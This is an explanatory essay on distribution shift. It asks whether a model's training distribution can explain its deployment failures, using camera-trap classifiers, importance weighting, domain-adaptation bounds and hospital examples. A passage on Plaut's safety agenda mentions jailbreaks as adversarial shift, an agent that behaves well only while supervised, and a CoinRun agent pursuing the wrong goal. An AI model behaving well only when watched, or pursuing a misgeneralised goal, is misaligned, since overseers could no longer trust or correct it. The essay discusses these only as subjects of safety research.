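# Is an AI system's training distribution a precise reference for judging its deployment failures?

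## What a training distribution is, and what would make it a precise reference

In machine learning, engineers collect a set of examples, fit a model to them, and then run the model on new cases. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which researchers assume the examples were drawn, and the *deployment distribution* is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that the system meets in use. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. When a model does well in testing and badly in the field, distribution shift is the usual explanation. This explanation treats the training distribution as a reference, meaning a fixed standard from which deployment has departed. Researchers in evolutionary medicine reason similarly when they trace some diseases to a difference between modern conditions and those to which human bodies are adapted, and critics have asked how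 well anyone knows the ancestral conditions. The same question applies to trained models, where the training distribution may or may not be definite enough to explain the failures that people use it to explain.

### A failure at a new camera

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier to name the animals in such pictures. They used twenty cameras in the American Southwest, ten for training, one for tuning and nine for testing. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images from the ten training cameras, taken on days held out of training, and in 41.04% of images from the nine new cameras. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but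 the error rate at the new cameras went from about 2.2 to 2.4 times the rate at the training cameras.

The two groups of cameras were in the same region and photographed the same species. The overall mix of species was also similar, and Beery and colleagues concluded that it probably did not account for the loss. That left the setting: vegetation, lighting, and the type and angle of the camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, makes the same comparison with 323 cameras instead of twenty. Its classifier also did worse at new cameras, scoring 31.0 out of 100 compared with 47.0 at familiar ones. The score gives every species equal weight.

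The new cameras differed from the training data, but so far this explains little. The held-out days at the familiar cameras differed from it too, since no two photographs are identical, and those differences did not double the error. Blaming a difference from training requires a reference that somebody can state, because it is the stronger claim that deployment departed from that reference in some respect and that there would have been fewer errors without the departure.

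### Dataset, process and distribution

"The training data" can mean any of three things. The dataset is the finite collection, here 13,553 labelled images, which anyone with a copy can count and inspect. The process is how the collection was produced. Here, a sensor triggered a camera that took a burst of up to five frames about a second apart, a biologist swapped the memory card each month, and experts sorted the pictures by species. The training distribution is a mathematical object that assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label, including pairs no camera has recorded. Because nobody observes this distribution, a researcher has to posit it, using the dataset and the process as evidence.

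More than one distribution fits the same dataset. Beery and colleagues picked their twenty cameras at random from a larger set, and picked the nine test cameras at random from the twenty. Suppose one team defines the training distribution as "pictures from these ten cameras". For that team, a picture from any other camera is *out-of-distribution*, meaning improbable or impossible under the stated reference. A second team defines the training distribution as "pictures from camera traps in this region". For that team, the new cameras are fresh draws from the same distribution, no shift has occurred, and the doubled error shows only that ten cameras are a small sample of the region's cameras. The teams have the same images and error rates but disagree about whether there was a shift. Season raises a similar difficulty. Vegetation and animals changed over the year, which made the test harder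 when the data was split at a single date, so Beery and colleagues alternated training days with test days.

The process that produces the data can build in a pattern that exists nowhere else. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recounts how a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but would have been useless on real patients. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) count the production of data as a separate source of uncertainty and warn of trouble if the process changes between training and deployment.

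### What the standard assumption buys

Most learning theory links the dataset to the distribution by assuming that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution. "Independent" means that, given this distribution, one example carries no information about the next. Camera-trap images break independence because frames taken a second apart show the same coyote in front of the same bush.

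The assumption matters because of *risk*, a model's expected loss under a stated distribution. For a model f, a distribution P, and a loss ℓ that scores how wrong an answer is,

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where x is the input, y is the correct outcome and E_P is the average over P. Nobody can compute that average directly, so training minimises the average loss over the dataset instead. If the examples are i.i.d. draws from P, a test on held-out examples then estimates how the model will do on further draws from P. It gives no guarantee about any other distribution.

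Some theorists doubt that P exists. In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that no true distribution lies behind the data, though they accept the idea as a useful idealisation for very stable set-ups such as gambling devices. They replace it with a finite pool of cases, from which a training set is drawn without replacement. If the training set is large enough and the class of models has limited flexibility, the error on the training set will be close to the error on the remaining cases in the great majority of possible draws. Their later version of the argument, *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), recommends dropping the assumption of a true distribution for social data in particular. A finite pool removes the need for an abstract distribution, but somebody must still decide which cases belong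 to it, such as whether it covers ten cameras or a region, and one season or a whole year.

A distribution's *support* is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability, and an example shows why it matters. Suppose night pictures make up 20% of a training distribution, and a classifier errs on 10% of day pictures and 40% of night pictures. Its risk in training is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If night pictures make up 60% of deployment, and day and night pictures are otherwise like those in training, its risk there is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%. An engineer who knows both proportions can forecast the extra errors. She can also try to reduce them by retraining with a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 on each night picture and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 on each day picture. If night pictures were outside the training distribution's support, computing the first weight would mean dividing by zero, and no reweighting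 of the training data could give the error rate on night pictures.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift are named after the factor that changes. The examples of covariate and label shift in the table below come from Dive into Deep Learning, and the footballer example comes from the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

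| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The relation between input and outcome | A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives cartoons |
| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs | What the inputs look like for a given outcome | A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay as they were |
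| Concept shift | The relation between input and outcome | Possibly the inputs, though they may change too | The right answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" changes when he moves clubs |

These categories depend on which features the data record. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) explicitly defines shift relative to a chosen set of features. Suppose a hospital's patients become older on average, and older patients are more likely to have the disease than younger patients with the same symptoms. If the records include age, the inputs have changed but their relation to the disease has not, which is covariate shift. If the records omit age, the same symptoms now indicate the disease more often than before, which is concept shift. An engineer could correct the model by reweighting if age is recorded, but would otherwise need new diagnoses.

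### The four parts of a mismatch

A shift can be harmless, and it counts as a mismatch only if performance suffers. Bourrat and Griffiths's *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* gives a general schema for mismatch claims with four parts: a unit, an actual environment, a reference environment, and a measure of performance on which the unit would do better in the reference environment than in the actual one. In biology, the unit is commonly a gene or an organism, the reference environment is usually the historical one to which it is adapted, and the measure is usually fitness.

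For an AI system, the unit is the trained model, the actual environment is the deployment distribution, the reference environment is the training distribution, and the measure is risk, where lower is better. The claim of mismatch becomes R_deployment(f) > R_training(f). In the camera-trap case, the unit is the classifier with its weights fixed, the actual environment is the nine new cameras, the reference environment is the ten familiar ones, and the measure is the share of images the classifier gets wrong. Both the unit and the reference environment are open to choice. The unit might be the classifier alone or the classifier together with the cropping step, which more than halved the errors. For the reference environment, Bourrat and Griffiths mention a proposal to assess organisms against an optimal environment instead of a historical one.

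They also rule out bad luck. If a tree falls on one of two identical organisms, the dead one would have done better elsewhere, but no biologist would call this a mismatch. On the evolutionary timescale, the relevant measure is expected fitness, which is an average over the conditions that a population meets. Risk is also an average. One misnamed bobcat at a new camera does not prove a mismatch, because the classifier also misnames about one animal in five at the old cameras. A *mismatch failure* is therefore a failure that occurs because deployment differs from the reference environment, where it would not have occurred at the same rate. The classifier gets about 41 of every hundred images from the new cameras wrong, and we would expect 19 of those errors anyway, given its error rate at the old cameras. The other 22 are the excess, but we cannot tell from the error rates which 22 they are.

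### Three tests of precision

The schema allows any reference environment, however vague, so judging precision requires separate criteria. The three below are working criteria, not established terms in the literature.

The reference is *identifiable* if two competent teams, given the same system and the same records, would pick out the same distribution. The two imagined teams at the camera traps would do so only if they first agreed on whether the population was ten cameras or a region. Similarly, Höltgen and Williamson argue that in predicting crime in the United Kingdom, the supposedly true probability of an offence can depend heavily on whether the population covers ten years or twenty when few people share a set of attributes. In biology, Bourrat and Griffiths treat the ancestral environment as a set of parameters in a model and call the ability to determine those parameters an important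 constraint on rigorous explanation.

The reference is *predictive* if departures from it forecast where the system will fail and how badly. The calculation with night pictures passes this test because it stipulates everything that matters, but real cases pass less easily. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested camera-trap models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were independent of the regional training data. A two-stage system, which first finds the animal and then classifies the cropped picture, named the species correctly in 90.1% of images. Two single-stage detectors trained on the same regional data were correct in 55.6% and 54.7%. If the regional data are the reference, all three systems faced the same departure from it, so the departure cannot explain the difference between them. The explanation may well be that the two-stage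 system also contained components pretrained on much broader collections, which put its full training distribution closer to the test images. But this explanation revises the reference after the result is known, and it assumes an answer to which stages of training count.

The reference is *attributive* if one can assign a given failure to the departure and not to another cause, such as a harder task or a mistaken label. Comparing R_deployment with R_training is not enough to do this. Koh and colleagues give the example of a detector that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If it trains on European fields and does worse on North American ones, the reason may be that wheat grows more densely in the American fields, which makes it harder for any detector, wherever its training pictures came from. They therefore hold the deployment data fixed and vary the training data. A detector that had seen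 some of the deployment regions in training scored 63.3% on them, against 49.6% for one that had not, so about fourteen points come from the difference in training.

Bourrat and Griffiths compare one unit in two environments, whereas this check compares two training histories in one environment. This check gives better evidence of cause, but it is harder to run because it needs labelled deployment data, which developers often lack. It also doesn't identify the kind of shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so an analyst has to choose between them based on prior beliefs about the case.

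On one view, the training distribution passes all three tests, because it is a well-defined mathematical object and failures follow from measurable departures from it. On a more limited view, it can pass them only for particular variables and stages of training, which someone has to choose and state. On a third view, the failures of *general-purpose models* need a different reference. Developers train these models on broad data in several stages, for uses not fixed in advance.

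## The view that the training distribution is an exact reference

The case for treating the training distribution as an exact reference comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model fitted to a sample will do on new cases. In this theory, a shift is any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment, which is the definition Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. A fixed model has the same risk under two equal distributions, so any gap between its risk in training and in deployment proves that the distributions differ. Supporters add that they can often use theory to predict the size of the gap, or at least bound it, before deployment.

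Suppose a hospital has a model that detects a disease from patients' records. The model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In the training distribution, 80% of patients are younger, so the model's risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

### What a held-out sample guarantees

The hospital cannot observe this 8% directly. It can set aside n patients, drawn independently from the training distribution, and keep them out of the fitting. Each of these patients then contributes a loss of 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) restate in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities lies far from its expected value. Applied here, it gives

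Pr(|held-out error − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 patients, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If the model errs on 8% of them, the hospital can state with at least 95% confidence that the risk lies between 6.6% and 9.4%. With only 1,000 patients, the margin is 4.3 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

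The formula doesn't depend on the kind of model or its number of parameters, so the guarantee is as good for a large neural network as for a checklist, provided that the held-out patients played no part in choosing the model. The error on the training examples has no such guarantee, because the fitting procedure picked the model for doing well on those examples. To get from training error to risk, theorists need a bound that holds for every model in the class at once. Its margin grows with the flexibility of the class, which they often measure by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models flexible enough to fit their training data exactly. In practice, then, precise knowledge of training risk comes from held-out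 tests.

### Forecasting error by reweighting

Suppose a second hospital adopts the model, and only 30% of its patients are younger. The held-out test still measures 8% to within 1.4 points, but 8% is no longer the risk that matters. *Importance weighting*, the method behind the weights on night pictures, recovers the new risk from the old test. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in deployment, and L(x) the model's average loss on that input. Then

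R_deployment(f) = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x).

The first step is the definition of risk, and the second multiplies and divides by p(x). The result is an average over the training distribution, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). At the second hospital, a younger patient from the held-out set gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and an older patient a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The forecast is 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%, and it requires no diagnoses from the second hospital.

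This is the strongest evidence for calling the reference exact, because the forecast can turn out wrong. If the second hospital later observes an error rate of about 15.5%, the change in ages accounts for all 7.5 additional points. If it observes 20%, that change leaves 4.5 points unexplained, and the hospital has to look for another cause.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that the weighted error on held-out cases is an almost unbiased estimate of deployment risk. On average, it exactly equals the risk of a model trained on one fewer example. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method, but it assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays fixed and that the ratio q(x)/p(x) is finite and known.

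They also compared cross-validation with and without the weights in a simulation, where they fitted straight lines to a curve. The 150 training points were centred on 1 and the test points on 2. They used each version to choose how strongly to weight the training points in the fit, and repeated this a thousand times. Ordinary cross-validation, which scores each option on held-out training points, gave an average test error of 0.356. The weighted version gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing with the test points themselves. When they estimated the two densities from samples instead of using the true ones, the errors were only slightly larger. A one-dimensional simulation is a favourable case, since densities are much harder to estimate when each input has thousands of features.

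The use of straight lines matters to this result. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with large samples, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the best weight for fitting a misspecified model, meaning one that cannot express the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curve must compromise between different parts of the curve, and the weights favour the inputs expected in deployment. If the model can express the true relation, no compromise is needed, and Shimodaira found that equal weights are best. The same shift in inputs can therefore affect different trained models differently.

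In practice, people have to estimate the ratio. One way is to mix equal numbers of records from both hospitals and train a second classifier to predict which hospital each record came from. In this mix, the odds that an older patient came from the second hospital are 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5, which is the weight computed above. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) estimates its weights this way and calls the probability that a record comes from the training population the "overlap score".

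Large weights make the forecast less certain. Weighted losses at the hospital range from 0 to 3.5 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 patients widens from 1.4 to 4.8 points. If older patients had made up only 0.1% of the training distribution, each would have a weight of 700. About ten of the 10,000 held-out patients would be older, and those ten would account for 14 of the 15.5 points in the forecast.

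Practitioners therefore often weaken the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on factors the analyst does not know, such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the outcomes. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) instead proposes choosing weights that match a few known summaries of the deployment conditions, without estimating the full ratio. Both methods are workable, but they approximate the exact correction. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

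### A limit on error when the relation may change

Importance weighting gives the wrong answer if the same symptoms call for a different diagnosis at the second hospital. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this possibility, but their theorem gives an upper limit on deployment risk instead of an estimate. It covers problems with two possible answers and requires two quantities besides the training risk.

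The first is a divergence between the two distributions. To measure it, Ben-David and colleagues take every pair of models in the class and compare how often the pair disagrees in training with how often it disagrees in deployment. Half the divergence, written ½d, is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. They chose this measure over the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs for two reasons. No finite sample is enough to estimate that difference accurately for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that are irrelevant to the models in question. For example, if record numbers at the second hospital begin with a different digit, but no model in the class uses the record number, the change cannot cause errors.

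The second quantity is λ = R_training(f\*) + R_deployment(f\*), where f\* is the single model in the class with the lowest combined error on both distributions.

Let D(f, f\*) be the rate at which the hospital's model f and the best joint model f\* disagree. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. If f errs on a case, either f\* errs on it too or the two models disagree about it. So R_deployment(f) ≤ R_deployment(f\*) + D_deployment(f, f\*).
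2. By the definition of the divergence, the models disagree in deployment at most ½d more often than in training. So D_deployment(f, f\*) ≤ D_training(f, f\*) + ½d.
3. When two models disagree about a case with two possible answers, one of them is wrong. So D_training(f, f\*) ≤ R_training(f) + R_training(f\*).

Substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first, gives

R_deployment(f) ≤ R_training(f) + ½d + λ.

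The full theorem has one more term, for the error in estimating d from finite samples.

Labelled cases from the first hospital are enough to measure R_training(f). We can estimate d from unlabelled records from both hospitals, again by training a classifier to tell them apart, although computing d exactly is intractable for common model classes. The approximation that Ben-David and colleagues use tends to underestimate d, but a valid limit needs a value at least as high as d.

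No one can measure λ without labels from deployment. Suppose the second hospital has exactly the same mix of patients as the first but diagnoses the disease in a borderline group, 10% of all patients, whom the first hospital would call healthy. The unlabelled records look identical, so d is zero, and only the second hospital's diagnoses could reveal the difference. But every model is wrong about the borderline group at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ accurately would not need to carry a model over from elsewhere.

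Users of the bound therefore assume that λ is small. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states this assumption openly. Sometimes there is a good argument for it. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones for one type of product, then tested them on reviews of another type. Words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for clothing, so a single classifier that does well on both probably exists. But this argument relies on knowledge about language that does not come from the training distribution.

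The bound is also loose, so it is of little use to the hospital as a numerical limit. Suppose the class contains two models that disagree about all older patients and no one else. They disagree on 20% of cases in training and 70% in deployment, so ½d is 50 points. The bound on deployment error is then 8% + 50% + λ, or at least 58%. The true error is 15.5%, and tossing a coin would give 50%. Ben-David and colleagues met the same problem with reviews of books and DVDs, whose estimated distance from clothing reviews was by itself well above one half. They present the bound as a guide to how error changes with distance and sample size, and in their experiment the more distant product types did have higher errors.

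Later theorists have sought better bounds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates two dozen families of bounds, about two-thirds of which contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. It also lists several proofs that a learner with only unlabelled deployment data can fail even when the relation between input and outcome stays fixed. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) aims for a fully explicit bound, in which deployment risk is at most training risk plus a computable function of the shift, the model's complexity and the sample size. For the size of the shift, the bound uses a limit that the developer either chooses or estimates from samples.

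*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) offers perhaps the most ambitious version of this view. Its learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. If it detects a significant shift, it may decline to produce a model. Otherwise, it outputs a model and a proof that the model's deployment error is nearly optimal, without assuming anything about the deployment distribution. The learner thus uses the training distribution to test whether a model should be deployed. The borderline patients still limit what the proof can show. If two hospitals had identical records but different diagnoses for these patients, the learner would receive the same inputs from each, and no single model could have a low error at both.

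### Deployment failures as failures of generalisation

Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, extends the view from error rates to the safety of AI systems in general. He argues that developers presumably saw a system behave well in training, since otherwise they would not have deployed it. If it then behaves badly in use, the likely cause is a difference between the two environments. He calls this *misgeneralization*, meaning incorrect behaviour under distribution shift. He allows for exceptions, including failures that were already present in training.

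Held-out testing gives the argument some support. If a system makes no errors on 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with at least 95% confidence, that its true error rate is below 1.4%. If it then fails on 5% of cases in deployment, a change in the cases is a much better explanation than chance. This inference concerns failure rates, so it is weaker for a single accident.

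Plaut applies the argument to many kinds of failure. Networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital do worse on X-rays from others. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. He also counts *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get past a language model's refusals, as an adversarial kind of distribution shift.

Plaut treats *alignment* in the same way. An AI agent is usually called aligned if its true goal matches the one its designer intended. Plaut objects that nobody can observe an agent's internal goal, and that the notion may not even be coherent. Since goals matter because they predict behaviour, he asks whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. An agent that behaves well only while people supervise it would then fail because of a distribution shift from supervised to unsupervised conditions.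 He thinks this approach complements talk of goals and has the advantage that researchers can test it directly.

After some shifts, the training data does not determine the right action. Plaut's example is a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with its training. In experiments with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall had been the same thing in training, so the training data did not determine which was the goal.

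The first hospital had some older patients, so the error rate on them could be used to forecast errors at the second. The robot's training distribution, by contrast, contains no vases, so reweighting cannot help. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still applies, but it is not very informative. If 30% of kitchens in deployment contain a vase, two models that disagree only about vases make ½d at least 30 points. This raises the limit on error by at least as much, and the limit is the same whether the robot will break every vase or none. In Plaut's most serious cases, the training distribution can be used to show that a situation is new, but not to forecast the harm.

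Plaut accepts this and builds his proposals on it. He doubts that developers can train on every situation a system will meet, because the world keeps changing after training ends. Better learning can't remove the ambiguity either, because the missing information is not in the data. Constant human supervision would be too slow and need too many people. He concludes that an agent should learn to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations, and then ask for help or fall back on a safe action such as doing nothing. This plan relies on the training distribution as a reference that the agent can consult while it works. The first results are modest. In CoinRun, some established methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did no better than asking for help at random.

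### What the view assumes

The training distribution is an exact reference only if it is known, its support overlaps with that of the deployment distribution, and the relation between input and outcome is the same in both. The mathematical results depend on these conditions to different degrees.

| Result | What the developer must know | Overlapping support | Relation between input and outcome | What it yields |
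|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound | Independent labelled cases from the training distribution | Automatic, since deployment has the same distribution | The same, for the same reason | Training risk within a stated margin |
| Importance weighting | The ratio q(x)/p(x), as well as labelled training cases | Necessary | Must stay fixed | An estimate of deployment risk |
| Bound of Ben-David and colleagues | Unlabelled cases from both distributions, as well as labelled training cases | Not necessary, but the limit can exceed 100% without it | May change, at a cost of λ | An upper limit on deployment risk |

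Knowing a distribution requires more than a large dataset. The hospital's forecast used the proportion of older patients at the second hospital, which somebody had to supply before the model was used there. If the second hospital's population keeps changing, the forecast needs a new proportion each time. The training distribution must also be definite. The two camera-trap teams would compute different weights because their populations differ.

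Overlapping support means that every input with non-zero probability in deployment also has non-zero probability in training. Tamang and colleagues list overlap among the assumptions of domain adaptation, the field that adapts models trained on one distribution to another with few or no new labels. The calculation with a weight of 700 shows that overlap in this strict sense is not enough for a useful forecast. The training set must also contain enough of the cases that are common in deployment.

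The fixed relation can take more than one form. The hospital's weights suit covariate shift, while the weights for label shift depend on the outcome alone, as in *Learning under Target Shift* (2026). Each correction is exact under its own assumption, but the two generally differ, so the developer has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

These assumptions are hard to meet even in the hospital example. The forecast of 15.5% assumes that the model errs on 20% of older patients at both hospitals. Suppose that "older" means over 65, and that most older patients are about 70 at the first hospital and about 85 at the second. If the model errs on 30% of older patients at the second hospital, its risk there is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%. The forecast fails even if the relation between symptoms, exact age and disease is the same at both hospitals, because it used two age groups instead of exact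 ages. An accurate forecast would have required the first hospital to record age more precisely and to have enough patients in their eighties to measure the model's error on them.

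## The view that it is a reference only for chosen variables and training stages

The forecast for the second hospital missed by 7 points because it described patients only by age group. People who take a more limited view of the training distribution expect such misses. They accept the mathematics of risk and reweighting but deny that a model has a single training distribution for judging every failure. In their view, someone must first specify the loss, the variables that describe a case and, if the model was trained in several stages, which stage to use for comparison.

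The choice of loss matters because the same shift can raise one loss and lower another. Suppose all the model's errors on younger patients are missed diseases, all its errors on older patients are false alarms, and the hospitals weight a missed disease ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The average weighted loss per patient is 0.8 × 5% × 10 + 0.2 × 20% × 1 = 0.44 at the first hospital and 0.3 × 5% × 10 + 0.7 × 30% × 1 = 0.36 at the second. The error rate nearly triples, from 8% to 22.5%, while the weighted loss falls by 18%. Whether the second hospital is a mismatch for the model depends on which loss the hospitals care about.

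### Splitting a drop in performance

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers the clearest tool for explaining the choice of variables. Its method splits a rise in error into three parts. The first comes from inputs that were familiar in training but hard for the model, and that turn up more often in deployment. The second comes from a changed relation between input and outcome, and the third from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

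Let L_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in training, and L_Q(x) its average loss on the same input in deployment. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x in training and deployment, S gives x a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The rise in risk is then the sum of three differences:

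- familiar but harder inputs: E_S[L_P(x)] − E_P[L_P(x)]
- changed relation: E_S[L_Q(x)] − E_S[L_P(x)]
- rare or unseen inputs: E_Q[L_Q(x)] − E_S[L_Q(x)]

Each of the two averages over S is added once and subtracted once, so both cancel out and the parts add up exactly to the total.

At the hospitals, with age group as the only variable, S is about 58% younger patients and 42% older ones. The model's error on older patients is 20% at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so the changed relation accounts for 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 of the 14.5 additional points. The earlier forecast left 0.7 × 10 = 7 points unexplained because it used the second hospital's mix, which is 70% older patients. The first hospital's mix, with 20% older patients, would give 0.2 × 10 = 2. All three figures come from the same 10-point increase in error on older patients, so the number of points attributed to the changed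 relation depends on a convention about whose patients to average over. Cai and colleagues accept that other shared distributions would also work, and they found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

The parts are useful because they suggest different remedies. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job, using only people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy was about 17 points lower on the general population, and the method assigned almost all of that drop to rare or unseen inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In another experiment, the training data overrepresented young people. Reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data, although the method still assigned most of the drop in accuracy to rare or unseen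 inputs. The boundary between "familiar but harder" and "rare" is therefore a rough guide to whether a developer needs new data, and Cai and colleagues call the way the method divides the drop between the two somewhat arbitrary.

### Recording one more variable

An analyst who knows only patients' age groups would attribute the unexplained 7 points to concept shift, because older patients seem harder to diagnose at the second hospital. Suppose both hospitals also record whether each patient is frail. The model does not use this information, but at both hospitals it errs on 10% of older patients who are not frail and 35% of those who are. At the first hospital, 40% of older patients are frail, so the error rate among older patients is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%. At the second, 80% are frail, so the rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30%.

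A forecast that uses age and frailty gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%, which is exactly the observed rate. The 7 points have become covariate shift, although the patients, the model and its errors are the same as before. The three-part method gives the same verdict:

| Part of the 14.5-point rise | Usual remedy | Age recorded | Age and frailty recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder inputs | Reweight the training data | 3.2 | 3.9 |
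| Changed relation | Label new deployment cases, or record more variables | 4.2 | 0 |
| Rare or unseen inputs | Collect more inputs of this kind | 7.1 | 10.6 |

The type of shift and its remedy therefore depend on what the records contain, as in the earlier example of records without age. If the records include frailty, the first hospital's data are enough for a forecast. Frail older patients are 8% of its patients and 56% of the second hospital's, so each gets a weight of 7. A held-out set of 10,000 patients from the first hospital would contain about 800 of them.

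Cai and colleagues produced the same effect with real data. They trained an employment model on people in West Virginia and left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed about 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the model's inputs and employment, with a standard error of about one point. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They had removed education on purpose, so the experiment shows that the method can detect the effect of a missing variable, but not that an analyst would guess which one is missing. Education also makes the model more accurate in general, so some of the nine points gained may be unrelated to the shift.

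*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. It measures covariate shift by how much information the inputs give about which environment a case comes from, and concept shift by how much the outcome adds to that information once the inputs are known. Suppose a hidden factor influences both inputs and outcomes and differs between environments. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, recording an additional variable that is informative about the outcome then increases covariate shift and reduces concept shift. At the hospitals, for example, recording frailty makes the two groups of patients easier to tell apart and removes the apparent change in the relation.

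The chosen variables can be the features that a neural network computes from an image, in which case the diagnosis depends on how the network was trained. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite images. Both were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One used ordinary training, while the other used DANN, a method that also takes unlabelled deployment images and pushes the network towards features that look alike in both periods. Both networks lost a little over seven points of accuracy. Cai and colleagues' diagnostic method attributed almost none of the ordinary network's loss to a changed relation between features and labels, but it attributed 5.3 points of the DANN network's loss to that cause. DANN had made the features look alike, but the same features now went with different labels in the two periods. Since the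 images were the same for both networks, the kind of shift can't be identified without specifying the features.

### How often the relation changes in tabular data

If the diagnosis depends on the records, it matters how complete records usually are. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the method to tabular data (data in rows and columns). They used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, and trained models on data from one place or year for use in another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and deployment data. In 87.2% of these pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 80%, for pairs in which it was the main cause.

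Individual cases varied widely. An income model lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A model of public insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, but only 13% of that loss came from such a change. Liu and colleagues had to construct a case where covariate shift caused most of a large drop, by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones.

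They conjecture that the relation changes so often because tables omit economic and political conditions that vary from place to place. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. The camera-trap failures fit this account, since a coyote photographed by a new camera should still be labeled a coyote. Census tables often leave out much more of the relevant information. The income task has nine input variables, so a finding that the relation changed partly reflects having too few variables.

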